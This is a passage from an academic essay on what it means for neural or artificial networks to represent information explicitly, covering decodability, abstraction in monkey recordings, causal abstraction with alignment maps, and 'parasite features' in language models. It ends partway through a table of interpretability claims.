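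Varying the candidate variables separately can rule out some of them. For example, testing with cats outdoors and dogs indoors can expose a decoder that relies on the background. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, a decoder for the ripeness of apples succeeds on neurons that respond only to colour, because red apples tend to be ripe. When some apples stay green as they ripen, the same neurons carry no information about which green apples are ripe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) includes a version of usable information for such cases that counts only what a decoder can extract about one variable beyond what another already provides.

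Choosing the wrong variable can also make a simple format look complicated. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to tell white pieces from black ones and got only 62–75% accuracy, but probes trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth layer.

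The two-unit code shows how this can happen. Let *a* be 1 if a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, and let *b* be 1 if that player is black. The piece is black when *a* and *b* are the same and white when they differ. A network could therefore make both ownership and turn easy to read even though no linear decoder could recover colour. If an investigator tested only positions with black to move, *b* would always be 1 and colour would match ownership. A linear decoder would then read colour almost perfectly from the same network.

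## Whether the definitions pick out one property

If the two-unit code includes the unit *d*, and *d* sends its answer to the lever, the speech system and every other process, then "same or different" is explicit under all four definitions. The unit is a symbol for the variable, the processes that receive its answer need no further computation, the system can report the answer, and a linear decoder can predict it. The definitions give different results when a case meets only some of these conditions.

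The table compares the definitions on seven cases. In the fourth, *d* exists but is not connected to anything. In the fifth, a warehouse computer gives each of 1,024 products its own random pattern over ten units. A lookup table has one entry per pattern, which records whether the product is fragile, and the computer finds that entry in one step.

| Carrier or system | Variable | Marr: has its own symbol | Kirsh: needs little computation | Psychology: open to report and new uses | Linear decoder can read it |
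|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | same or different | No | Depends on the reader | Depends on access | No |
| *a*, *b* and the product unit *c* | same or different | No | Depends on the reader | Depends on access | Yes |
| "the fifth root of 3125" | the number five | No | No, for most people | Not until the person works it out | Yes, among roots from 1 to 9 |
| *d*, unconnected | same or different | Yes | No | No | Yes |
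| Scrambled product code with a lookup table | fragile or not | No | Yes | Depends on access | Almost certainly not |
| Lever wired to respond when *a* and *b* differ | the rule itself | No | Only for carrying it out | No | The test doesn't apply |
| Blindsight | whether a light changed | Unknown | Yes for guessing | No | Unknown |

The first two rows differ only in the unit *c*, which changes the result under the linear definition but not under Marr's. Applying the other two definitions requires facts about the readers.

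The linear test has to be applied to a set of phrases, because a decoder has to predict something that varies. Suppose the carrier is the phrase "the fifth root of N", where N is the fifth power of a whole number from 1 to 9. Each of these powers ends in its own root, as 7,776 ends in 6, so a decoder that gives the last digit a weight of one and the others zero is always right. Most people don't know this and have to multiply. The root passes the linear test because a simple decoder exists, but Kirsh's definition depends on what a particular creature has to do.

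The unconnected *d* separates definitions that describe a carrier from those that describe a whole system. Baker and colleagues mention a real counterpart, neural activity that correlates with an intended movement but drives no muscle. Such activity can be an ideal signal for controlling a robotic arm. Once an engineer connects the arm, a reader can use the activity at once, although its format hasn't changed. In practice the format and the reader may be hard to separate, since research on macaques suggests that the animals can control such devices mainly with patterns of activity already well established in their brains.

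In the warehouse, fragility has no regularity that a weighted sum could use. By Cover's count, a linear decoder with ten units can reproduce fewer than 10²⁴ of the more than 10³⁰⁸ ways to label 1,024 patterns. The lookup table can reproduce any of them in one step, so fragility passes Kirsh's constant-time test. But the table needs an entry for every pattern, so each extra unit doubles its size, and 20 units require more than a million entries. The constant-time test doesn't measure this use of memory, only the number of steps.

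The last two rows are difficult for different reasons. The lever's rule never varies within the system, so a decoder has nothing to predict. In blindsight, the patient's guesses show that some process can use the information, but behaviour alone doesn't show whether the brain has a symbol for it or holds it in a linear format.

### Marr's trade-off in a high-dimensional code

The definitions conflict most sharply over Marr's claim that a representation makes some information explicit at the expense of other information. A population with enough neurons can make almost every grouping of a set of stimuli linearly decodable at once. By the linear definition, making some groupings explicit then doesn't require leaving others implicit.

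Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, measured how closely real neural populations approach this. Two monkeys held down a button and saw one of four pictures. They had to release the button for two of the pictures and keep holding it for the other two, and a correct response brought a reward for only two of the four. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four pictures changed without warning. After seeing one picture under the new rules, the monkeys did better than chance on pictures they hadn't yet seen under those rules, which showed they had learned that the rules changed together.

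Four pictures under two sets of rules make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. Three of these divisions correspond to the set of rules in force (the *context*), the reward and the correct action. Most of the others have no obvious meaning. *Shattering dimensionality* is the average accuracy of a linear decoder over all 35 divisions, where guessing scores 0.5. If it is high, a linear reader can produce many different responses from the same population.

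*Cross-condition generalisation performance* is a stricter test of one variable. The investigator fits a decoder to some conditions and tests it on others. For example, the investigator might train a decoder to tell the two contexts apart using only rewarded conditions, then test it on unrewarded ones. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable *abstract* if its score, averaged over the possible ways of splitting the conditions, is reliably higher than it would be if the conditions lay at random positions in the space of firing rates.

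They recorded 629 neurons in the hippocampus and 749 in the dorsolateral and anterior cingulate areas of prefrontal cortex. Just before the neurons could respond to a new picture, their activity carried information about the previous trial. Shattering dimensionality was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral area and 0.74 in the anterior cingulate. Nearly all the groupings were decodable, but very few were abstract. Context and reward were abstract in all three areas. Action was abstract in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, where an ordinary linear decoder could still read it.

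After the picture appeared, shattering dimensionality rose to 0.88 or 0.89 in every area. A linear decoder for the dorsolateral area identified the context about 90% of the time but performed at chance on new conditions. Before the picture appeared, a decoder for the anterior cingulate had been equally accurate, and its accuracy on new conditions was about 80%. Ordinary decoding accuracy therefore wasn't enough to determine which kind of code an area was using.

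Generalisation was also somewhat related to behaviour. The monkeys' generalisation score for context was lower before errors than before correct responses, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral area and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. Bernardi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decoding accuracy, which showed no significant difference. But ordinary accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same three areas. The falls in the two prefrontal areas were nearly as large as those in generalisation, and the estimates for ordinary accuracy were about three times as variable. The data therefore don't show that the monkeys' performance depended more on generalisation than on decodability.

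The contrast was clearer in an artificial network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. Almost any division of the digits was linearly decodable from its last hidden layer (shattering dimensionality was 0.96), but only the two divisions it had learned were abstract.

High shattering dimensionality usually goes with poor generalisation, but Bernardi and colleagues show that it doesn't have to. If the conditions form a square, like the states of *a* and *b*, two variables generalise but the diagonal grouping isn't linearly decodable. The product unit *c* bends the square out of its plane, which makes that grouping decodable, and the first two variables can still generalise well.

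Even when "same or different" is decodable, a decoder trained on some of the states may not generalise to the others. Suppose an investigator fits a decoder to the states 00 and 01 of *a* and *b*, with *c* included. Only *b* differs between them, so the simplest decoder outputs "different" whenever *b* is 1, which is wrong for both 10 and 11.

A short calculation shows that the variables can't all have positive scores. Each score compares two pairs of states, and the states within a pair have different values of the variable. One list records how much each unit changes from the first value to the second in one pair, and another list records the same change in the remaining pair. Multiplying the lists unit by unit and adding the results gives the score. A positive score means that a decoder using the first list as its weights puts the other two states in the right order. A negative score means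 that it reverses them, and zero means that it gives them the same output. Each variable has two such comparisons, and the table gives their total.

| Code | *a* | *b* | Same or different |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| *a* and *d* | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| *a*, *b* and *d* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to zero, as it must for any code with four states. Let x, y and z be the lists of changes from 00 to 10, 01 and 11, and let x·y mean the sum of their products. The three totals are

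a: 2x·z − x·y − y·z

b: 2y·z − x·y − x·z

same or different: 2x·y − x·z − y·z

and each product cancels out when one adds them. The same cancellation occurs across all 35 groupings of eight conditions. It doesn't fix the scores that Bernardi and colleagues measured, because their decoders learned from several conditions at once and had to cope with noise, but it fits their finding that few groupings were abstract.

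Marr's trade-off therefore applies again to a reader that has to learn from a few conditions and respond correctly in new ones. A reader can avoid the trade-off if it has learned from every condition and the code has enough dimensions, or if it already has the right connections. In the last row of the table, every variable has its own unit, but two units change together across the two states used to fit the decoder, so the fit doesn't determine which one matters. A neuron connected only to *a* would avoid this ambiguity.

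The best compromise depends on what the system has to do. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes a range of codes. At one end, random patterns of activity allow many different responses but generalise poorly. At the other, a one-dimensional code generalises well but keeps only the information a single task requires. Codes that give several variables separate directions lie in between.

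### Explicitness as a cost of extraction

Many of the disagreements disappear if "explicit" means that a given reader, with given resources, can extract a variable at low cost. Let K(V; C, R) be the lowest cost at which reader R can obtain the variable V from the carrier C, with an acceptable rate of error. The variable is explicit in C for R if K is below some limit, and the lower the cost, the more explicit it is. Each of the four definitions then amounts to a choice of reader and limit:

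| Definition | Reader | One step | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marr's | A process that looks up symbols | Reading one symbol | One step |
| Kirsh's | The creature or system in question | Whatever it can do at once | None on his later scale |
| Psychologists' | Speech, planning and other general processes | Using the information without recoding it | One step for each process |
| Linear decodability | A neuron connected to the whole population | A weighted sum and a threshold | One step |

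With *a*, *b* and *c*, Marr's reader has to look up three symbols and do some arithmetic, while the neuron needs one step, so each verdict is correct for its own reader. The phrase about the fifth root takes little computation for a decoder that uses the last digit, but much more for a person who multiplies. The warehouse code takes little time but a lot of memory, so whether it counts as explicit depends on which of the two is limited. A neuron that received the unconnected *d* could read it easily, but no amount of computation would let any reader in the actual system do so.

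The same approach covers Marr's trade-off if it also counts how much a reader has to learn. A linear reader trained on all four states can extract "same or different" from *a*, *b* and *c* as quickly as it can extract *a*, but it has to be trained on more states to find the right weights. The definition of usable information doesn't count this extra training.

A drawback of this account is that it makes "explicit" a relation between a variable, a carrier, a reader and a limit. A neuroscientist who says that an area makes object identity explicit has specified only the variable and the carrier. One could fairly say that the account describes a family of properties with a common form. But these properties are similar enough to compare, because changing only the reader or the limit turns one into another.

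The fit with Marr is also imperfect. A reader that compares *a* and *b* in one step extracts "same or different" as easily as a reader of *d* does, but only the reader of *d* has a separate symbol to read. This difference matters when an experimenter intervenes on the code. If the code has all three units, she can flip *d* and change the answer without disturbing any process that reads *a* or *b*, whereas if it has only *a* and *b*, she has to change one of those values. Ease of extraction doesn't capture this separateness, which anyone who shares Fodor's view of symbols will regard as the more important property.

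### Representation, use and the cases left over

The argument that the definitions pick out several properties starts from examples in which information takes little computation to extract but lacks other properties that people expect to go with this. Baker and colleagues distinguish four aspects of an internal state. It may carry information, the information may be *useful* for the system's goals, the information may be in a *usable* format, and the system may *actually use* it. For example, a rat in a maze may have a linearly decodable record of the texture of the walls. The record is usable, but it doesn't help the rat find the way out. If the rat starts looking for a place to climb, the same record becomes useful without any change in format.

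In the frog, too, evidence that an animal uses information doesn't settle the information's format. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, responds to small dark moving spots and controls how it catches prey. But they still dispute the format of this information and whether its content is "food" or "small moving object". There is good evidence that the frog uses this state, but whether a linear decoder is the right model of what reads the state remains unanswered.

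Baker and colleagues arrange these aspects into three levels of representation. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it. Level 2 requires the information to be useful or in a usable format, and they place linear decoding here. Level 3 requires the state to affect later processing or behaviour. The levels suit different projects, and a higher one isn't necessarily better. For example, a foreign phrase that someone has memorised without understanding may later help them learn the language. It can count as a representation at Level 2, but doesn't count at Level 3 until it affects what they do.

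Only the usable format corresponds to explicitness defined as how easily information can be extracted. The scheme is therefore compatible with the unified account, as long as easy extraction isn't taken to establish the other aspects. But it is a reason not to use "explicit" for all of them at once.

Pohl and colleagues divide the evidence differently, into *sensitivity*, *specificity*, *invariance* and *functionality*. Let s be the feature of interest, r the neural response and n some other feature. With I for mutual information and H for *entropy*, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, the first three are

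sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

Sensitivity is what fraction of the uncertainty about the feature s the response removes, and specificity is what fraction of the response's variation s explains. Invariance is high if n explains little of the response's remaining variation when s is fixed. Functionality means that later processes use the response as a source of information about s. Showing this requires causal evidence.

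The first three measures do not depend on format. For "same or different", the pair *a* and *b* has a sensitivity of 1, because it carries the whole bit. Its specificity is 1/2, because the pair has two bits of entropy, and its invariance to *a* is 0. Adding *c*, or replacing *b* with *d*, leaves all three numbers unchanged, because each new carrier is a one-to-one re-description of the original pair. A claim about explicitness therefore also requires a description of the reader, which Pohl and colleagues treat as part of the study of functionality.

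Their measures are instead useful for determining which variable a response represents. Magnetic stimulation of parietal cortex, for instance, impairs people's ability to process the number of items in a display, which is evidence of functionality. But in one brain-imaging study, the number that evoked the strongest response at a site depended on the size of the items. The area might therefore represent a mixture of number and size rather than number alone, and a decoder for number could succeed in either case.

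Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that successful decoding is a poor guide to what the brain represents. They reject the "decoder's dictum", the principle that decoding information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. Many researchers trust the principle for linear decoders because a neuron could perform a similar computation. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

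Their best examples come from functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called *voxels*. Linear decoders can read the orientation of stripes from voxels in V1, although a typical voxel is wider than the columns of neurons that prefer each orientation. Researchers disagree about why this works. Each voxel might happen to sample some columns more than others, or the decoder might rely on the large-scale layout of V1 or on responses to the edges of the pictures. In another study, decoders identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, although V5/MT+ is specialised for motion. Decoders applied to voxels can also miss information that single neurons carry. They could not distinguish individual faces in the front part of the macaque's face-processing system, where single neurons distinguish them strongly.

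These cases are weaker evidence against linear decodability as a definition, because no neuron takes blood oxygen as input. In the unified account's terms, the investigators measured how hard it is to extract the information from the wrong carrier. Recordings of neurons avoid that problem. If a weighted sum of firing rates predicts a variable for new items, a neuron with those inputs and weights could extract it. Ritchie and colleagues are right that decoding doesn't show that information is used, but they go too far in saying that it can't show that information is usable.

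A good match between a brain area and a set of features doesn't show that the area's own code consists of those features. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. The two notations are systematically related, so the decoding could succeed without their sharing a format.

Linking decoding to behaviour helps only partly. In one imaging study, decoders could read the category of a shape from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. The category signal disappeared on trials that people got wrong, but only in the later area. That suggests the later signal is closer to the one that guides the response. But Ritchie and colleagues point out that information in an early area can predict behaviour even if the brain has to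 reformat it before using it.

The difficulty of extraction thus accounts for the two-unit codes, the fifth root, the unconnected signal and the lookup table. It doesn't account for the lever's rule, because the rule is part of the reader. That reader doesn't extract the rule from a carrier, so the difficulty of extraction is undefined. Tacit information therefore needs its own category. An engineer could work out the rule by examining the wiring, but then the engineer would be the reader and the wiring would be the carrier.

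Blindsight partly fits, because the process behind the patient's guesses can extract the information with little computation, while the processes behind confident report cannot. This describes how the responses differ but does not explain why the patient has no experience of seeing. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own scheme. The visual states in blindsight can meet the requirements of all three levels, so a theory that explains consciousness by representation has to add another condition.

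## Causal abstraction and the need for an assumption about encoding

A decoder can show that a network's activations carry a variable in a usable format, but not that the network uses the variable. In an artificial network, an investigator can test this more directly by changing any activation and observing the effect on the output. *Causal abstraction* uses such interventions to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The network's parts must match the algorithm's variables in such a way that changing a part has an effect corresponding to that of changing the matching variable.

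Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the definition with a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. A child or an animal sees two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair either match or differ, and the subject has to judge whether the two pairs are alike in this respect. Two diamonds and two smiling faces are alike because both pairs match. A diamond with a circle and a smile with a frown are also alike because neither pair matches. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons and other primates have not succeeded at it.

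An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second does. Each pair is a copy of the two-unit code, and the last step makes the same comparison between B₁ and B₂. Another algorithm might compare the first pair and then do everything else in a single step. The two algorithms always give the same answers, so nobody can tell from the answers alone which one a network implements.

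### Swapping part of a state

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of a state with the value it would have under another input. Suppose the base input is two diamonds and two smiles, and the source input is a diamond, a circle and two smiles. In the algorithm, B₁ is "same" for the base and "different" for the source. Running the algorithm on the base with B₁ taken from the source changes the answer from "alike" to "not alike", because B₂ is still "same".

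The investigator then does the same to the network. She runs it on the source, copies the activations she matched to B₁, pastes them into a run on the base, and lets the later layers compute the output. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of trials in which the network's output is the same as the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues wrote a small network by hand in which the matching is easy. One hidden unit is active when the first item has a higher value than the second, and another is active when the reverse is true, much like the two gates that can compute *d* in the two-unit code. Together these units correspond to B₁. Trained networks rarely have units that match so neatly. An earlier study found no set of neurons that matched B₁ in a trained network, but found a match after rotating the space of a layer's activations.

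A re-description of this kind is an *alignment map*. It is an invertible function φ that turns the activations h into an equal number of new coordinates, some of which the investigator assigns to each variable. The intervention then has three steps:

1. compute φ(h) for the base and for the source
2. replace the base's coordinates for B₁ with the source's
3. apply φ⁻¹ to get ordinary activations, and run the rest of the network on them.

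To find a map, researchers usually choose a family of functions and train one of them until the network's outputs under intervention match the algorithm's. This method is called *distributed alignment search*.

The choice of family matters even for the two-unit code. Suppose one layer holds only *a* and *b*, and later layers compare them. An investigator wants to test whether this layer already has a part that stands for "same or different". She uses the map that replaces *b* with *d*, and copies *d* from the source 01 into the base 11. This gives *a* = 1 and *d* = 1, which converts back to the state 10, and the network outputs "different", as it should. Every swap of *d* produces one of the four ordinary states, and the correct answer for that state is always the one the test requires. Any network that does the task correctly will therefore score 100%, wherever and however it compares the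 units, because the map itself computes the comparison.

The rotation that turns *a* and *b* into their difference and sum is a harder test. Swapping the difference between the same two inputs gives *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5, a state that no input produces. If the later layers check whether *a* − *b* is far from zero, they output "different" and the swap succeeds. If they compare *a* + *b* − 2*ab* with a threshold of 0.5, any swap that should change the answer gives exactly 0.5. The result depends on how the later layers work, so it is informative about the network as well as the map.

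### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this problem. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are *countable*, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
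- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer, without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training if their weights and activations are exact real numbers. The third assumption can in principle fail for models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

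The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, only countably many patterns of activation can occur in a layer, so each pattern can be assigned its own real number. The map can therefore make every new coordinate identify the whole pattern, and with it the input and any earlier interventions. Any one of these coordinates is then enough to determine the value of any variable in the algorithm.

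Swapping coordinates then creates combinations that no input produces, with one coordinate identifying the source and the others identifying the base. The algorithm determines the right answer for each combination. Some pattern in the layer leads to that answer, and so do uncountably many others, because slight changes to the pattern don't affect the answer. The inverse map can therefore send each new combination to an unused pattern that leads to the right answer. The network then gives the right answer under every intervention, even if its own processing doesn't resemble the algorithm at all.

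The map works like the warehouse computer's lookup table. The network only has to keep inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, because constructing the map requires perfect knowledge of the network. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited set of examples.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised a simpler version of the problem. They argued that if any pairing of physical states with computational states counts, then even ordinary objects implement computations that nobody would attribute to them. A common reply was that the pairing must also respect cause and effect. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger argument because its maps already meet this requirement.

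### Aligning networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues then tested how easily such maps can be learned. They used the two-pairs task, with each item given as a list of four numbers, and trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons until it was right more than 99% of the time. They compared three kinds of map: no re-description, linear maps (rotations and reflections) and nonlinear maps made from invertible neural networks.

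With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that computes both B₁ and B₂ fell substantially in the third layer. An investigator might conclude that the network holds these comparisons in a convenient format only in its earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the comparisons are held.

The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on the first layer of untrained, randomly initialised networks. Guessing would score about 50%, since the task has two answers. Simpler maps gradually became more accurate as the networks were trained.

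The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. Here the order is ABBA, so the algorithm outputs the first name.

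Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. Alignment was worse for the two smallest models after training than before, possibly because late training concentrated their activations in a few directions. The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect alignment at every stage of training. Linear maps approached perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

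These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model preserves information about the sentence in a scrambled form but has no method for finding the right name, so the map must supply that method.

But nonlinear maps didn't always succeed. A third algorithm for the two-pairs task copies the first item into its only intermediate variable and then computes the answer. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the trained network solves the task and the theorem suggests that a suitable map exists. Further tests indicated that the network's activations do encode the first item, so Sutter and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the limited capacity of their maps.

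Geiger and colleagues take this failure as a sign of how complicated the guaranteed maps must be. A nonlinear map of limited size can evidently still distinguish between algorithms, but the algorithm with the higher score may just be the one that is easier to imitate with such a map.

### The map as a definition of "explicit"

Choosing a family of maps raises the same problem as choosing a family of decoders, except that a powerful map can supply a whole algorithm instead of a single variable. Each limit on the map therefore implies a view about which information the network holds explicitly:

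| Maps allowed | Assumption about encoding | Nearest definition of "explicit" |
|---|---|---|
| No re-description | Each variable has its own neurons | Marr's |
| Linear maps | Each variable has its own directions | Linear decodability |
| Any invertible function | None | Anything the layer carries is explicit |

The match in the middle row is only approximate, because linear maps allow some formats that linear decoders don't. For example, rotating the two-unit code gives "same or different" its own coordinate but doesn't make it linearly decodable.

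Unlike decoding, interventions test how the network's own later layers respond. But the investigator still has to decide how much computation the map may perform before those layers receive the result. Methods from research on probes, such as control tasks and plots of accuracy against complexity, can help measure that computation. Sutter and colleagues point out that these methods never settled which probe to use, and they expect the same difficulty with maps.

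They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly, and otherwise an explicit trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They lean towards the linear assumption because linear maps followed Pythia's progress, but admit they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so these maps too may contribute part of the solution.

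### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that almost any algorithm can count as implemented if the family of maps is wide enough. They discuss a circuit with two intermediate units for the two-pairs task. The first unit records whether the first pair matches, but only the second, which computes the final answer directly from all four items, affects the output.

Comparing the two units shows whether the second pair matches, so an invertible map can turn them into B₁ and B₂. To set B₁ under this map, however, the investigator must both fix the value of one unit and replace the rule by which the other computes its value. Most people would deny that the circuit really works by comparing the results of two comparisons.

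Geiger and colleagues think the circuit does implement that algorithm, in a minimal sense. Anyone with the map can predict and control the circuit through B₁ and B₂, and change one without disturbing the other. They doubt that a causal explanation could offer more if the only aim were to explain one fixed system on a fixed set of inputs. But people usually want to know what a system will do with untried inputs or after further training, and this requires a map that reflects how the system itself works.

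Suppose a child succeeds at Premack's task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows. This prediction is reasonable only if the parts of her mind that compare faces can also take in arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of language models in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict performance on variants of a task. For instance, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might use Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

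The experiments on untrained networks seem to be a problem for this reply. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out inputs and noted that their learned maps generalised to those inputs. If predicting the effects of interventions on new inputs were enough, the perfect alignment with an untrained Pythia model would count as a good explanation of that model.

In a further experiment, however, the test sentences contained none of the names used for training, and the learned map's accuracy was low. This is like testing a decoder on new items rather than just on new trials. The algorithm should work for any names, so a map that works only for familiar ones hasn't captured it. An untrained model also fails a simpler test. The algorithm completes the sentence with "Juana", but without an intervention the model has no tendency to do so.

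The reply therefore succeeds if the new inputs differ in kind from the old ones and the predictions cover the network's behaviour both with and without intervention. It doesn't give a general rule for choosing maps. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

### Parasite features

Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't guarantee a genuine match either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network's activations. One direction separates inputs by some property, and moving the activations along the other changes the output. Together, they give the false impression that the property controls the output.

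Suppose unit *g* is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and has no effect on the rest of the network. Unit *n* determines the verb, which is singular if *n* is negative and plural if it is positive. Every sentence has a singular subject, "the man" or "the woman", so *n* is always −1. Now describe the state by *g* and *m* = *n* − *g*, which is an invertible linear map, and swap *g* between the two sentences:

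| State | *g* | *m* | *n* = *m* + *g* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the man" | −1 | 0 | −1 | singular |
| "the woman" | 1 | −2 | −1 | singular |
| "the man" with *g* from "the woman" | 1 | 0 | 1 | plural |
| "the woman" with *g* from "the man" | −1 | −2 | −3 | singular |

Swapping *g* now seems to show that feminine subjects take plural verbs, although the network never uses gender to choose a verb. The verb changes because holding *m* fixed forces *n* to move with *g*. A rotation is less flexible, and at 45 degrees the same swap moves *n* only from −1 to 0, exactly on the boundary.

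The general theorem requires that the first direction separates the inputs clearly, that the second reliably controls the output, and that the inputs within each group don't vary too much. An invertible linear map can then create the false feature even if the two directions are perpendicular. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They found such features in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activations and then applies an invertible linear map to only two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, one of these maps made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so this case is unlikely to mislead anyone. The second case concerns a more plausible variable, whether a two-digit addition carries a one.

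For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. Replacing the first sum's carry variable with the second's should change the first answer to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations didn't reliably produce this change, but the more flexible map did. To find out why, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space that the map had found. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by ten. When they tested a genuine feature, whether a verb's subject is singular or plural, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.

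Removing the two-dimensional space from the model's activations barely affected its addition. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random two-dimensional spaces. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on the space, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The result also doesn't rule out a carry variable, since the model might encode one nonlinearly.

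A parasite feature resembles the unconnected unit *d*, because nothing in the network uses the information until the map connects it. An earlier debate concerned similar "interpretability illusions", in which the separating direction has no effect on the output and the steering direction is inactive on ordinary inputs. Parasite features can occur without either condition, so they may be more common.

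### Which re-descriptions keep variables separate

An investigator may match each variable to its own group of units, or *block*. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies the largest class of maps that re-describe the units while preserving every such match. A map in this class may apply any invertible function to each block separately and then rearrange the units. Every map outside the class destroys at least one match.

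Their example of a map outside the class is the same as the change from *a* and *b* to *a* and *d*, except for the order of the units. Suppose the algorithm's variables are the values of *a* and *b*. In the original code, the investigator can set *b* to 0 by fixing one unit. In the new code, *b* is 0 when *d* equals *a*, so the investigator has to copy the current value of *a* into *d*, because no fixed value of *d* works for every value of *a*.

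Some maps that mix blocks still preserve a particular match. For example, with two pairs of binary units, a map can flip both members of the first pair whenever the third unit is 1. This mixes the pairs but never changes whether the members of the first pair are equal, so the match with an algorithm that uses only B₁ and B₂ still holds.

On this account, a map can cause problems by mixing variables, whether or not it is linear. A nonlinear map is harmless if it stays within one block, but a rotation across two blocks may not be. The maps in the 2025 theorem mix all the variables, since each new coordinate depends on the whole state. But Zaghw and colleagues start from blocks that already match the algorithm's variables, so their result doesn't give an investigator a way to choose blocks in a trained network.

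Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without proposing what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If they aren't, the two networks count as having the same interpretation.

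Sun and Toneva tested their method on 600 transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The networks used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, and sorting algorithms scored 0.01 when compared with counting algorithms. The method can therefore distinguish networks that use different algorithms even when they all do the task well. But it measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's, so two networks that hold the same variables in different nonlinear formats could appear to use different algorithms.

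## What each kind of interpretability claim requires

Sutter and colleagues showed that interventions on a network's activations are informative only if the investigator assumes something about how the network encodes information. The same is true of probes. Which assumption is reasonable depends on what she wants to claim. Suppose she trains a linear probe on one layer of a language model to predict whether a film reviewer liked the film. She might make any of five claims, which need different evidence. If the probe succeeds on new reviews, she might conclude that the layer contains information about the reviewer's opinion, that an outside observer can extract it with little computation, that the next layer can extract it, or that the model uses it. If the probe fails, she might conclude that the information is absent.

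| Claim | Sense of "explicit" it needs | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | None | Any decoder that works on new data | A proof that the activations follow the same distribution whatever the variable's value |
| An outside observer can read it cheaply | Linear decodability, or usable information for a stated family of decoders | A simple decoder that works on new items and beats a control task | Simple decoders that fail despite ample data |
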